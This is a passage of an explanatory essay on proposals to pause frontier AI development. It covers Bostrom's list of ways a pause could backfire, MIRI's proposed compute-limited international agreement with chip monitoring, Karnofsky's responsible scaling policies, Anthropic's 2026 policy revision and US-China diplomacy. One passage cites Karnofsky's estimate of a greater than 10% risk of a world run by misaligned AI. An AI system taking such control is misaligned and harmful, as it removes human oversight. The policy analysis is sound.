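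Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most work through one of five mechanisms, and the evidence for them varies.

Work may move to less careful developers, in other countries or in secret. The best evidence is how close rivals are. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, though rivals would catch up more slowly if they had less American work to learn from.

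A pause that exempts national security could push AI development into military programmes, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. Calls for a pause might also convince governments that AI offers a strategic advantage worth competing for. This is still a prediction for AI, but there is historical reason to take it seriously. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a vast secret biological weapons programme.

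Chips and better algorithms may pile up during a pause and cause a jump in AI capabilities afterwards. According to Gan, the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. In his model, the extra chips from a year's pause would double the speed of a company's research when it resumed. This mechanism has the best numerical support, but the jump is avoidable if the rules also limit chip production or the computing power used for capability research after the pause.

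People who call for a pause too early may lose credibility and be ignored later. The 2023 open letter is the obvious test of this. Many AI company employees still signed the 2026 letter about pacing, so any loss of credibility was far from total.

A temporary halt may become permanent, or governments may build powerful systems of control to enforce it. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended within months and OpenAI's halt within weeks, which suggests that pauses run by developers are more likely to end too soon than to become permanent. Those cases are weak evidence about a global ban with inspectors, because nobody would be free to restart the work.

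Bostrom also mentions possible benefits. For example, a failed campaign for a pause could still bring more money for safety research. His list shows that the details of a pause matter, but he assigns no probabilities, so the list cannot show that pausing is worse than continuing.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom distinguishes a pause by a leading company, which uses up its lead, from a government moratorium and an international prohibition. How long each pause could last depends on who is left outside it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The AI Futures Project estimated about a year for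 a halt by the leading country.

| Pause | How long before outsiders catch up | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader spends its lead | Probably a few months | Needs no inspectors and ends by itself | Too short to achieve much |
| A national moratorium | Six months to a year | Stops every company in the country | Work moves abroad or to the military |
| An international agreement | A couple of years with only the United States and China, possibly decades if global | Rivals stop together | Secret projects, or a ban that never ends |

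Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it avoids most of the ways a pause can backfire. But it is currently unclear who is leading, and whoever it is has a lead of only a few months. He thinks a national moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement against AI forces it on them. A government could instead allow launches that meet a safety standard, though writing a sensible standard would be difficult.

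If American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems became possible, neither could pause alone without falling behind. Bostrom suggests that they might then agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. Such an agreement would avoid much of the risk that a pause becomes permanent, and it fits his view that a pause achieves most when the capability already exists.

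### MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They propose a much longer halt that could last decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. People could keep using today's AI systems, but developers could not train substantially more capable ones.

The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, four times that limit. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² it would need neither.

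To verify compliance, governments would first find existing AI chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. At about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the prohibited level, so a small hidden cluster would be of limited use. Inspectors would also check whether the monitored chips were running existing models or training new ones.

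Limits on chips are not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. If the computation needed for a given result halved each year, a training run at the legal limit ten years from now would match one about 1,000 times larger today. The agreement therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

That research ban is the weakest part of the plan, because a better algorithm can fit in a notebook and is much easier to hide than a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that the coalition could change the limits over time. They concede that advances in AI could still make the agreement less effective. The agreement would probably work better as a way to slow development for some years than as a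 guarantee for decades.

Another objection is that the plan gives two governments great power over everyone else's technology. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they expect less of it than on the present course. They also admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that people would lose benefits from more capable AI. They accept these drawbacks because they regard even a 10% chance of extinction as intolerable. Anyone who shares Bostrom's concern for people now dying of disease could reject that judgement without disputing the 10%.

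The most immediate difficulty is that neither government has agreed to it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases the danger of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, while the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. If so, cooperation is in each country's own interest. But leaders have to believe this, and believe that their rivals do too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet and propose building up to the agreement in stages.

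### Promises to pause under stated conditions

In October 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a middle course in *We're Not Ready*. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers continued on roughly their current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause at once and also stop building the most useful chips. Since not everyone did, he feared a partial pause. He thought a law limiting large training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, but a pause by executive order would be bad if it was poorly enforced and the next president was likely to cancel it.

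Karnofsky preferred responsible scaling policies, in which a company states in advance which capabilities would require stronger protections and promises to pause if those protections are not ready. People who think the danger is remote can accept such a promise because they don't expect it to require a pause, while people who think the danger is near get a pause when they believe it matters. Companies could also test and improve the rules before governments wrote stricter ones into law. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, and some readers questioned whether these ties had influenced him.

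Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. On 24 February 2026 it published a third version without the promise to pause (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and that it turned several into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not weaken the protections already in place. In a passage of the policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

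According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky supported the change and now regards the earlier specific commitments as a mistake. Others felt misled, and one participant in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the old policy as binding.

The two-player example shows why the old promise was hard to keep. A developer that slows down regardless of its rival risks scoring 10 while the rival scores 40. A promise to pause if others do avoids that loss, but it achieves nothing until somebody can check who has paused. Abandoning a public commitment also gives rivals less reason to trust the next one, a drawback missing from the company's argument. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some work without any such promise, but only for weeks.

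### Where governments stand

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, June 2026) described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. Ferguson thought only money and physical limits were slowing either race, and he saw little sign of an arms control agreement. The US government had opposed rules made by individual states and left regulation to Congress.

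President Trump then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

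*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a racing model to the accord and distinguishes three sources of pressure to race: impatience, the danger each company imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Auditors could make the danger more visible, and if companies shared the audit results, each could be surer of what its rivals were doing. But a company that slows down under the accord still loses ground in the contest. Preventing that would take a rule that binds every competitor, such as the law Amodei called for in November, but Trump opposes binding rules.

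After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries planned another exchange by November. An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but a joint pause would also require each to let the other verify that its largest training runs had stopped.
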